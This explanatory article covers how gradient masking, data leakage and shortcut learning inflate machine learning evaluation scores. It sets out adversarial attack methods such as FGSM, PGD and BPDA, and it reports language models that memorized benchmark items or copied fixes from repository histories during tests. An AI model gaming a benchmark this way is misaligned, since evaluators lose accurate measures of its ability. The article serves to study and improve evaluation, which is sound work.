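# Gradient masking, data leakage and shortcut learning: three ways an evaluation can overstate progress

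## What test accuracy and robust accuracy measure

Gradient masking, data leakage and shortcut learning can each make a machine learning model score better in an evaluation than it performs in use. Data leakage and shortcut learning make a test too easy because the model can get answers right by means that will be missing or misleading in use. Gradient masking makes the attack too weak in security testing, where a researcher attacks a model to see how well it holds up. Each is an evaluation artifact, a feature of the measurement that raises the score even though the model lacks the claimed ability or robustness.

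### Test accuracy

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an answer such as "cow". Training adjusts the parameters using examples with known answers. To test the model, researchers usually first split their examples at random, then fit the model on one part (the training set) and count its correct answers on the other (the test set). Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. Model builders may use the training set however they like and compete for the best results on the test set.

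According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark, and this practice has spread from engineering into the empirical sciences, where it contributed to a 2024 Nobel Prize.

The reason for holding examples back is that a model can do perfectly on its training set by storing it. What researchers want to know is the *expected risk*, the average loss over the whole population of cases:

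$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $m_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $D$ the distribution the cases come from. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a bad answer. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so expected risk is the error rate over the population, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

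Researchers can't test a model on the whole population, so they average its loss over a test set. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it doesn't tend to be too high or too low, and its error shrinks as the test set grows. If a model's true accuracy is 90% and the test set has 10,000 items, chance will typically move the measured accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

All of this depends on the assumption, stated in the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020), that the training data, the test data and the data the model receives in use are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each item is drawn independently from the same distribution. A near-copy of a training item in the test set violates independence, and a test set from one hospital violates the same-distribution condition if the claim is about hospitals in general.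 A random split makes the test set resemble the training set, but it doesn't make either set resemble the data the model will receive in use.

It also matters who holds the test set. In a modeling competition, an outside party keeps it from the contestants until the end. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, point out that a scientist who uses machine learning in research typically has the entire dataset while she builds the model, and that this is often how leakage starts.

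### Robust accuracy

Expected risk is an average, so a model with very low expected risk can still fail badly on particular inputs. Those failures may be tolerable when inputs occur by chance, but much less so when someone chooses the inputs.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a logistic regression model, which does little more than compute a weighted sum of pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It got 1.6% of the images wrong. They then shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), choosing the direction of each shift to hurt the model. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can easily read digits with changes of that size.

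A figure like that means little without a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). An attacker with *white-box* access knows the whole model, including its parameters, while one with *black-box* access can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Researchers write $\epsilon$ for the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Most often $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single pixel, with no restriction on how many pixels change. Serban and colleagues also describe limits on the number of altered pixels and on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

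Some papers measure pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so values of $\epsilon$ can't be compared without checking the scale. The 0.25 in the digit experiment would be about 64 on the larger scale, and an $\epsilon$ of 8 on the larger scale is about 0.03 on the smaller. On either scale, $\epsilon$ should be small enough that the correct label stays the same, since otherwise the model's changed answer might be right.

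With the limit in place, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the quantity a defender would like to make small, now commonly called the *adversarial risk*:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(m_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and the constraint under the max limits the change in each pixel to $\epsilon$. The formula still averages over the population, but it now averages the worst-case loss for each input. If the loss only counts right and wrong, an image counts as a failure if the model misclassifies it under even one permitted change. Adversarial risk can never be lower than expected risk, because leaving the input unchanged is always permitted.

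Researchers cannot find the max by checking every allowed image, because there are too many. The standard handwritten digit images have 784 pixels, so even an attacker who can only raise or lower each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ has $2^{784}$ images to choose from, a number with 237 digits. Researchers instead run an *attack*, a procedure that searches for a damaging change, and report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after that attack.

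### How an attack searches

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. Training already uses backpropagation to compute gradients with respect to the parameters, and the same method can compute the input gradient with little extra computation.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

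$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. This crude rule works because small effects add up. In a model that sums $n$ pixels with weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel moves by only $\epsilon$. For the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, FGSM finds exactly the worst permitted change. A deep network is a curved function that FGSM treats as linear, so the change it finds may not be the worst one.

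*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(m_\theta(x_t), y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the edge of the permitted range. The attack's name includes "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues start the attack from a random point within the range and repeat it from other random points.

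The choice of attack can greatly change the measured accuracy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an undefended classifier of photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, by altering each image to push the model towards the category it rated least likely. With $\epsilon$ at 16 on the 0–255 scale, the model kept 29.5% accuracy against a single-step attack and 0.7% against the same attack in many steps. Testing with only the single-step attack would therefore have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

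An attack is a search for an adversarial example, and it can fail even when one exists. The procedure always outputs an image, but the model may classify that image correctly, so Kurakin and colleagues call it a "candidate" adversarial image. A successful attack shows that the model can be fooled on that input, while a failed one shows only that this attack, with this many steps, didn't find an adversarial example.

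Unlike test accuracy, robust accuracy errs in one direction. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that the loss an attack reaches can fall short of the true maximum but never exceed it. Measured risk therefore errs on the low side, by a shortfall the paper calls *obscurity*, and reported robust accuracy errs on the high side. A better attack reduces this error, but a larger test set does not.

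For some models, the measured robust accuracy may be only slightly too high. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that another restart would have gained little on their networks. They concede that there could be isolated maxima with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks do not find. Their networks also had informative gradients, so the result offers little reassurance about models that don't.

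### Leakage, shortcuts and gradient masking

*Data leakage* means that information reaches the model, in training or at test time, that it would not legitimately have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that set out to predict high blood pressure and included, among the model's inputs, whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure. People mostly take those drugs because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the prediction is trivial for them and the input is no use for a new patient. (Kapoor and Narayanan use the word more broadly, and also count an unrepresentative test sample as leakage.)

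A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark by using an unintended cue, and fails where the cue is absent or reversed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. A rule based on shape would have earned the same score on the original test, so that score could not show which rule the network had learned.

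Leakage and shortcuts can overlap. The star-and-moon network received only information it was supposed to have, since the location of a shape is part of any picture, whereas the drug record should not have been in the data at all. But a model that relies on the drug record is also following a rule that fails for new patients, and one could fairly call that a shortcut too.

*Gradient masking* means that a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them, so gradient-based attacks fail. On an undefended model, the loss climbs quickly along the gradient and stays high, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes, and an attack that follows the gradient will find adversarial examples. On a masked model, following the gradient does not raise the loss in this way. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives the example of a nearest-neighbour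 classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example. It has no useful gradient, but it often still misclassifies adversarial examples made for a smoother version of itself. Masking can be deliberate or accidental, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) reserves the terms gradient obfuscation and obfuscated gradients for masking that results from a defense's design.

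Suppose someone rounds the digit classifier's output so that it returns 3 or 7 instead of a probability. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and FGSM adds $\epsilon$ times zero to the image. The attack therefore returns the original digits, and the measured error under attack drops from 99% to 1.6%. But the rounded model gives the same answer as the old one on every image, including the earlier adversarial ones. Uesato and colleagues note that anyone can make a model non-differentiable in this way without removing its adversarial examples.

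### Negative and positive controls

Laboratory instruments can give a signal when there is nothing to detect, or fail to give one when there is. Scientists' standard precaution is to run extra cases whose outcome they already know.

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. The researchers test the candidate compounds alongside two controls. The *negative control* lacks the thing that is supposed to produce the effect. Here it is a well with no compound, which should show 0% inhibition. If biofilm fails to grow there anyway, something else is stopping it, and a candidate's apparent success may have the same cause. The *positive control* is a well where the effect should appear. It contains an antibiotic known to work and should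 show 100% inhibition. If the effect doesn't appear there, the experiment cannot detect inhibition, so a candidate's failure is not evidence that the compound doesn't work.

The US public health agency CDC (2023) prescribes both controls in the instructions for its COVID-19 test. A tube of manufactured viral RNA must give a positive result, and sterile water checks for contamination. At the start of the pandemic, state laboratories found that the agency's first kits gave a signal even with no viral material present. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* traces this signal to two causes: contamination in one component of the test, and a design flaw in another that let parts of the test react with each other.

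A negative control must also be exposed to the fault it is meant to detect. In epidemiology, *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires the control to share the sources of bias in the comparison that researchers care about. For example, water prepared on a clean bench in another room would test negative even if the main bench were contaminated.

Machine learning has counterparts to both. A researcher can remove the legitimate signal from a test and see whether the model still scores above chance, or plant something an attack should find and see whether the attack finds it. Leakage, shortcuts and gradient masking all raise the reported score, but the same checks may not catch all three, because high test accuracy is evidence that an ability is present, while high robust accuracy is evidence that a search found little. For example, the rounded digit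 classifier will correctly drop to chance on blank images, but this result won't reveal that the attack on it never changed a pixel.

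## How leakage and shortcuts make a test too easy

Leakage often starts with an ordinary-looking step in preparing the data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort the cases they found into eight types, which fall into three groups. (A *feature* is one of the inputs a model receives, such as a patient's age.)

| Group | Type | Example |
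|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers report accuracy on the same patients they trained the model on. |
| | Preparing the data before splitting it | They copy rare cases to balance the dataset and then split it, so copies of one case land on both sides. |
| | Choosing features on all the data | They keep the genes that best track a disease across all patients, including the test patients. |
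| | Duplicates | The dataset contains one photograph twice, and the split puts a copy in each set. |
| Illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | A model that predicts high blood pressure receives the patient's record of blood pressure drugs. |
| Test set does not represent the population of interest | Temporal leakage | A model trained on data from 2020 "predicts" events of 2010. |
| | Non-independent samples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, though the claim is about new patients. |
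| | Sampling bias | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. |

Choosing features on all the data can make a test too easy, even if the researchers never fit the model to a test patient. Among thousands of genes, some will correlate with the disease by chance in any group of patients. If the researchers keep genes that happen to correlate with it in the test patients too, those coincidences will later look like successful predictions.

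Splitting the data first and leaving the test set alone until the end prevents most errors in the first group. Non-independence is harder to prevent. For example, proteins from the same family resemble each other, so a random split puts relatives in both the training and test sets. Researchers who know the families can keep each one in a single set, but in many datasets nobody knows which items are related. Illegitimate features have no subtypes because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject.

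Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own fields. The 2023 version draws on 22 reviews from 17 fields and counts 294 affected papers. The 2022 preprint had counted more affected papers (329) from fewer reviews (20), also in 17 fields. All the reviews found leakage. Where the preprint gives the number of papers examined, the share with errors ranges from 11 of 58 in software engineering to all 62 in a radiology review.

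Neither total measures how common leakage is in science as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan call theirs a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But people probably write such reviews about fields where they already suspect trouble, so the shares they find may be higher than usual.

### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined how leakage had affected the conclusions of research on civil wars. Political scientists long used logistic regression to explain why civil wars start. More recently, some have tried to predict civil wars from features such as GDP, poverty rates and whether a country is a democracy. Several papers reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), predicted them far better than logistic regression, and some claimed near-perfect performance.

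A systematic search found 124 papers. Twelve of them focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the twelve, the only four that claimed complex models were superior. All four had appeared in top-10 journals in political science and international relations.

Three of the errors go back to one dataset. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) *imputed* its missing values, which means they filled the gaps with estimates based on the values that were present. They did this for the training and test data together, so gaps in each could be filled using data from the other. If the table also includes the outcome, the estimates can carry information about whether a war broke out. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the imputed dataset. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different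 mistake by including features that were stand-ins for civil war.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and compared the models by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random case with a war above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. After the corrections, the complex models in three of the papers did no better than logistic regression. In Wang's paper, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Researchers had built the logistic regressions to explain past conflicts, not for prediction.

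All the models used the same data, and leakage affected logistic regression too, but complex models gained more from it because they can fit a wider range of patterns, including spurious ones. According to the preprint, readers could not have caught these errors from the papers, but a questionnaire that Kapoor and Narayanan propose (the "model info sheet") would have revealed each one.

A comparison can still be unsound after leakage is fixed. Nine of the twelve papers compared models without reporting significance tests or margins of error. Blair and Sambanis reported that their model beat several alternatives, with an AUC of 0.85, but their test data included only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The 95% confidence interval for that AUC runs from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over the alternatives was not statistically significant.

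### How test items reach language models

Developers build a large language model in two stages. *Pretraining* produces a base model that has learned to continue text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. *Post-training* then adjusts the model with selected examples and feedback. Nobody can read all of the training text, and benchmark questions get into it, a problem researchers usually call *contamination*.

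*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways benchmark material gets into training data. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files. They also pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Post-training datasets may include material that resembles the benchmark. Some developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores.

The developers of Soofi S, an open model from a German consortium, wanted to teach it common question formats, so they built a dataset by rewording training questions from 25 benchmarks. After the release, outsiders found that the dataset also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in English and in machine-translated German. The developers had not seen the problem in the training measurements they were watching. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the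 consortium traced the mistake to GPQA's lack of a separate split on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The developers disclosed the mistake in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) and removed their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark.

Developers filter their training data, usually by searching for passages that share a long run of words or characters with a test item, but this misses reworded items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the publicly released training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, training items that look different from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. For instance, the programming benchmark MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does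 the same job with different names and comments. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They also found verbatim copies of about half of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's post-training data. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score but has since fixed the problem. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run the same search on it.

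### How much contamination adds

In the most informative studies of how much leakage raises a score, researchers add test items to the training data themselves. If they only find an item already there, they can't tell how much it raised the score, because the model might have answered correctly anyway. Comparing leaked items with clean ones isn't enough either, because popular, easy questions may also be the ones that people copy most.

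Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text that included from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorized the solutions and learned no mathematics that they could apply to other problems. When the researchers let the models choose less likely words more often, the most contaminated models' scores dropped by up to a factor of 40.

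Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used larger models, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, and wrote 2,048 new database and programming tasks. Each task had a code and four possible answers, and a private list matched the code to the correct answer. The task contained no clues to the answer, so a model that had not seen the list could only guess and would be right 25% of the time. Singh then trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same tasks, so that differences in task difficulty could not explain the difference in their scores.

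Seeing the answers added 6.3 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 3.2 to 10.7 points depending on the model and the type of task. The average gain was also 6.3 points on reworded tasks, and 4.1 points on versions with a different database layout or programming interface.

Rewording wiped out the gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but left it intact in Singh's. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a solution that could run to hundreds of words, and one wrong turn could ruin it. Singh's models only had to connect a code with an answer, and that connection was the same in every version of the task. Neither experiment shows how much to subtract from a commercial model's score. Singh's tasks were impossible without the leaked answers, whereas commercial models can solve many benchmark questions on their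 own and so have less to gain from leakage.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to reproduce a realistic level of contamination. They estimated from the Olmo 3 data that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They then trained three models on data that contained, at that rate, reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems based on short stories. These models scored 13 to 17 points higher than models trained only on clean data on the items they had seen reworded, and 10 to 11 points higher on the half they had not seen in any form. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the unseen half arose because the clean model got worse during training.

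### Whether contamination changes the ranking

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and if contamination helps all models equally, the comparison doesn't change. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models did on original and paraphrased versions of the same questions. A model that has memorized the original should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

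A result like that could just mean that the method misses contamination, so Xiao and Cheng also tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test set produced an effect of about 19 percentage points, while training on legitimate data produced roughly none. The method missed models trained on paraphrased test questions, which is how GPQA got into the Soofi data. Comparison with newly written questions detected those models. On the 47 public models, the ranking from the new questions still correlated at 0.972 with the original.

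The 47 models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, though, and newer ones seem to differ more from each other. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four recent base models by giving each a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test set, word for word and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a typo in one of the problems. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

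To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE dropped from first to last of the four models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, the DeepSeek model lost 1.5, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3.

The evidence that ERNIE's developers trained it on test questions is about as direct as it could be without seeing the data. The new ranking is much weaker evidence, because the adjustment also removes credit for questions the model could have solved without having seen them. On GSM8K, the adjustment automatically marked 80% of the items wrong, and ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%. If ERNIE really could solve 90% of such problems, it would get 90% of the remaining 20% right, for a score of about 18%. The adjusted score is therefore roughly what we'd expect from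 an excellent model, so it doesn't show how good ERNIE is at mathematics. The adjustment also errs in the other direction, because it misses any item that a model memorized but did not reproduce exactly.

Post-training may have similar problems, although the evidence is less direct. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks on a computer, grades the work with tests hidden from the model. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appear only in those tests, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. In one task, a harmonization in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for these voices, so the model could have guessed them. A more capable model will also guess more hidden requirements even if no tests leaked.

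### Benchmarks that developers have abandoned

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source software projects, using hidden tests to check the code. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers had checked. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could recall some of them in detail. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's ID number, reproduced details of the problem and the exact fix. The second is that many tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had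 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. Some of the tests require a particular function or parameter name that isn't in the problem description. A solver is unlikely to guess that name, but a model that has seen the original fix may remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and the approximate software version that introduced it. On problems like these, having seen the answer can help a model more than being a better programmer.

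OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, this time because of faulty tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Ganhotra points out that memorization was also a known concern, as OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5 had attached a note about it to the SWE-Bench Pro score.

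Leakage can also happen during the test. Software projects keep a history of all changes, so a model given a project's full history can find the fix it is being asked to write. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from these histories. The research group Epoch AI avoids this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting everything that came after the original problem report and cutting off network access (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Neither step removes what a model memorized during training.

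### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by learning a shortcut, even if it has seen no test items or forbidden information. Geirhos and colleagues, whose network told stars from moons by their location, sort the rules a model might learn by how widely they work. Some rules work only on the training examples and fail on an ordinary test set. A shortcut works on the training examples and on test data from the same source, but fails on data from elsewhere. The intended rule works on all of these. Training rewards any rule that gives right answers on the training data, so a model may well learn a shortcut if it is easier to learn than the intended rule.

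*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *spurious correlation*, which is a property of the data, from a *shortcut*, which occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. One way to write this down is to let $s(x)$ be some cue in the input $x$, such as the location of a shape. The correlation is spurious if $s(x)$ predicts the correct label in the distribution the data came from, but not across the cases the task is supposed to cover. The model takes the shortcut if its answer depends on $s(x)$. A dataset can therefore contain a spurious correlation that some models ignore, and the score alone won't show whether a given model uses it.

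In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for disease, gave an AUC of 0.861.

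The pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Scores can drop at a new hospital for many reasons, so the researchers also varied the share of pneumonia cases in each training source. When both sources had the same share, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training sources. When one source had ten times the share of the other, the network's score rose on new images from those sources but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used an image's source as a cue.

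In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. This rule works well on MNLI, a large benchmark for the task. Of the training examples it applies to, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it. But it fails on "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which use the same words although neither implies the other. The researchers generated thousands of pairs designed to defeat this rule and two related ones. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On the pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, it scored less than 20%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

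Models with similar MNLI scores can differ widely in how well they handle word order. In a follow-up experiment, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained BERT 100 times on the same data and changed only the random elements of training. All 100 versions scored 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, such as the lawyer and the judge.

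### What a fresh test set can expose

The most useful practical difference between the two artifacts appears when someone draws a new test set from the same source. Suppose a model can really solve a share $a$ of the questions in a population, and has memorized the answers to a random share $q$ of the test items. Its expected score is

$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

which is too high by $q(1-a)$. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorized a quarter of the test will score 70%. On a fresh test set, $q$ is zero and the score drops to 60%.

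Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions using only a cue that agrees with the right answer in 95% of cases from one source. The model will score about 95% on every test set from that source. Only a test on data from a different source will expose its reliance on the cue. If the cue is unrelated to the answer there, the model will do no better than chance, and if the cue is reversed, it will score about 5%. Zech and colleagues would not have learned what the Indiana images showed by testing their network on a million more images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

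Researchers have used new test items to look for contamination in language models. As *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) recounts, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, and some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. However, making new items exactly as hard as the old ones is difficult. When Xiao and Cheng paraphrased HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, the rewording made the questions harder. Clean models lost about 21 points, as much as deliberately contaminated ones. They could correct for this only because they had clean models to compare with.

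Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved on MuSR items that they had never seen in any form, so testing them on new MuSR items would have missed much of the contamination. In a separate experiment with heavier training, training on exact copies of half the test set raised Olmo 3's accuracy on the other half from 66% to 87%. The model didn't improve on another benchmark of detective stories, but this is weak evidence because its accuracy there was close to chance to begin with.

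On MBPP, training on exact copies of test questions added 17 points on those questions and only 2 on the rest, so a fresh test set would have exposed most of that gain. Fresh test sets reliably expose memorized answers, but they can miss a model that has learned how a benchmark's questions work.

### Where leakage ends and shortcuts begin

The MuSR result is hard to classify. It involves leakage, since a developer who wants a valid MuSR score shouldn't train on reworded MuSR items. But if the model learned a trick that works on MuSR and not on other reasoning problems, it is also following a shortcut.

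Illegitimate features, such as the record of blood pressure drugs, raise the same difficulty, and so does the pneumonia network studied by Zech and colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan list that study's finding under leakage, as a case of sampling bias, while Geirhos and colleagues use the same study as an example of shortcut learning. They disagree because of their definitions. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage takes in many shortcuts, since it covers any spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They acknowledge that earlier authors did not include sampling bias, but they include it because it has the same cause as other leakage and also inflates scores.

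If leakage covers only information that the model would not legitimately have in use, the drug record is still leakage, but the marks that identify a hospital are not, because they will be on every X-ray that a doctor gives the model. The network wrongly uses them as a sign of pneumonia, which makes them a shortcut.

Leakage and shortcuts require different fixes. If the drug record is the problem, a researcher can delete that column, retrain the model and trust the same test set again. Hospital marks are harder to remove because they are part of the image, and she may not know which pixels carry them. She needs X-rays in which the hospital doesn't predict the disease, which can come from a hospital already in the data. If all the images come from Mount Sinai, for example, identifying the hospital can't help the network tell sick patients from healthy ones.

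## How gradient masking makes an attack fail

A robustness test with sound images and labels can still produce a score that is far too high if the attack misses adversarial examples. Most attacks on image classifiers follow gradients to find these examples, and gradient masking makes those gradients useless.

The direction of each PGD step depends only on the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the image doesn't change. If the gradient points the wrong way, the image changes but the loss doesn't rise, and after hundreds of steps the model may still classify the image correctly. The researcher then counts the model as robust on that image, just as she would if no adversarial example existed.

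A small gradient alone doesn't stop PGD, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. It moves a pixel as far for a gradient of $10^{-16}$ as for a gradient of 1. PGD fails only if the gradient is exactly zero or has the wrong sign for many pixels.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe how the design of a defense can produce such gradients. They divide these obfuscated gradients into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and they give a way to attack each kind. (A model can also learn to mask its gradients during training, for instance when it trains on one-step attacks.)

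### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is one that doesn't exist or is incorrect, often because the defense contains a step that isn't differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the value $x$ of each pixel with a row of $l$ digits. Digit $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten digits, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 is above the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. If an attacker brightens the pixel to 0.69, the row stays the same, so the gradient is zero. Just past 0.7 the seventh digit changes to 1, and the gradient doesn't exist at that jump. Changing the pixel can still fool the model, but the attacker can't use the gradient to work out which change will do so.

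Athalye and colleagues' correction is *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, but on the way back replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that roughly matches it. For thermometer encoding, they used

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

This function rises steadily once the pixel is brighter than the threshold, so it has a usable slope where the real encoding has none.

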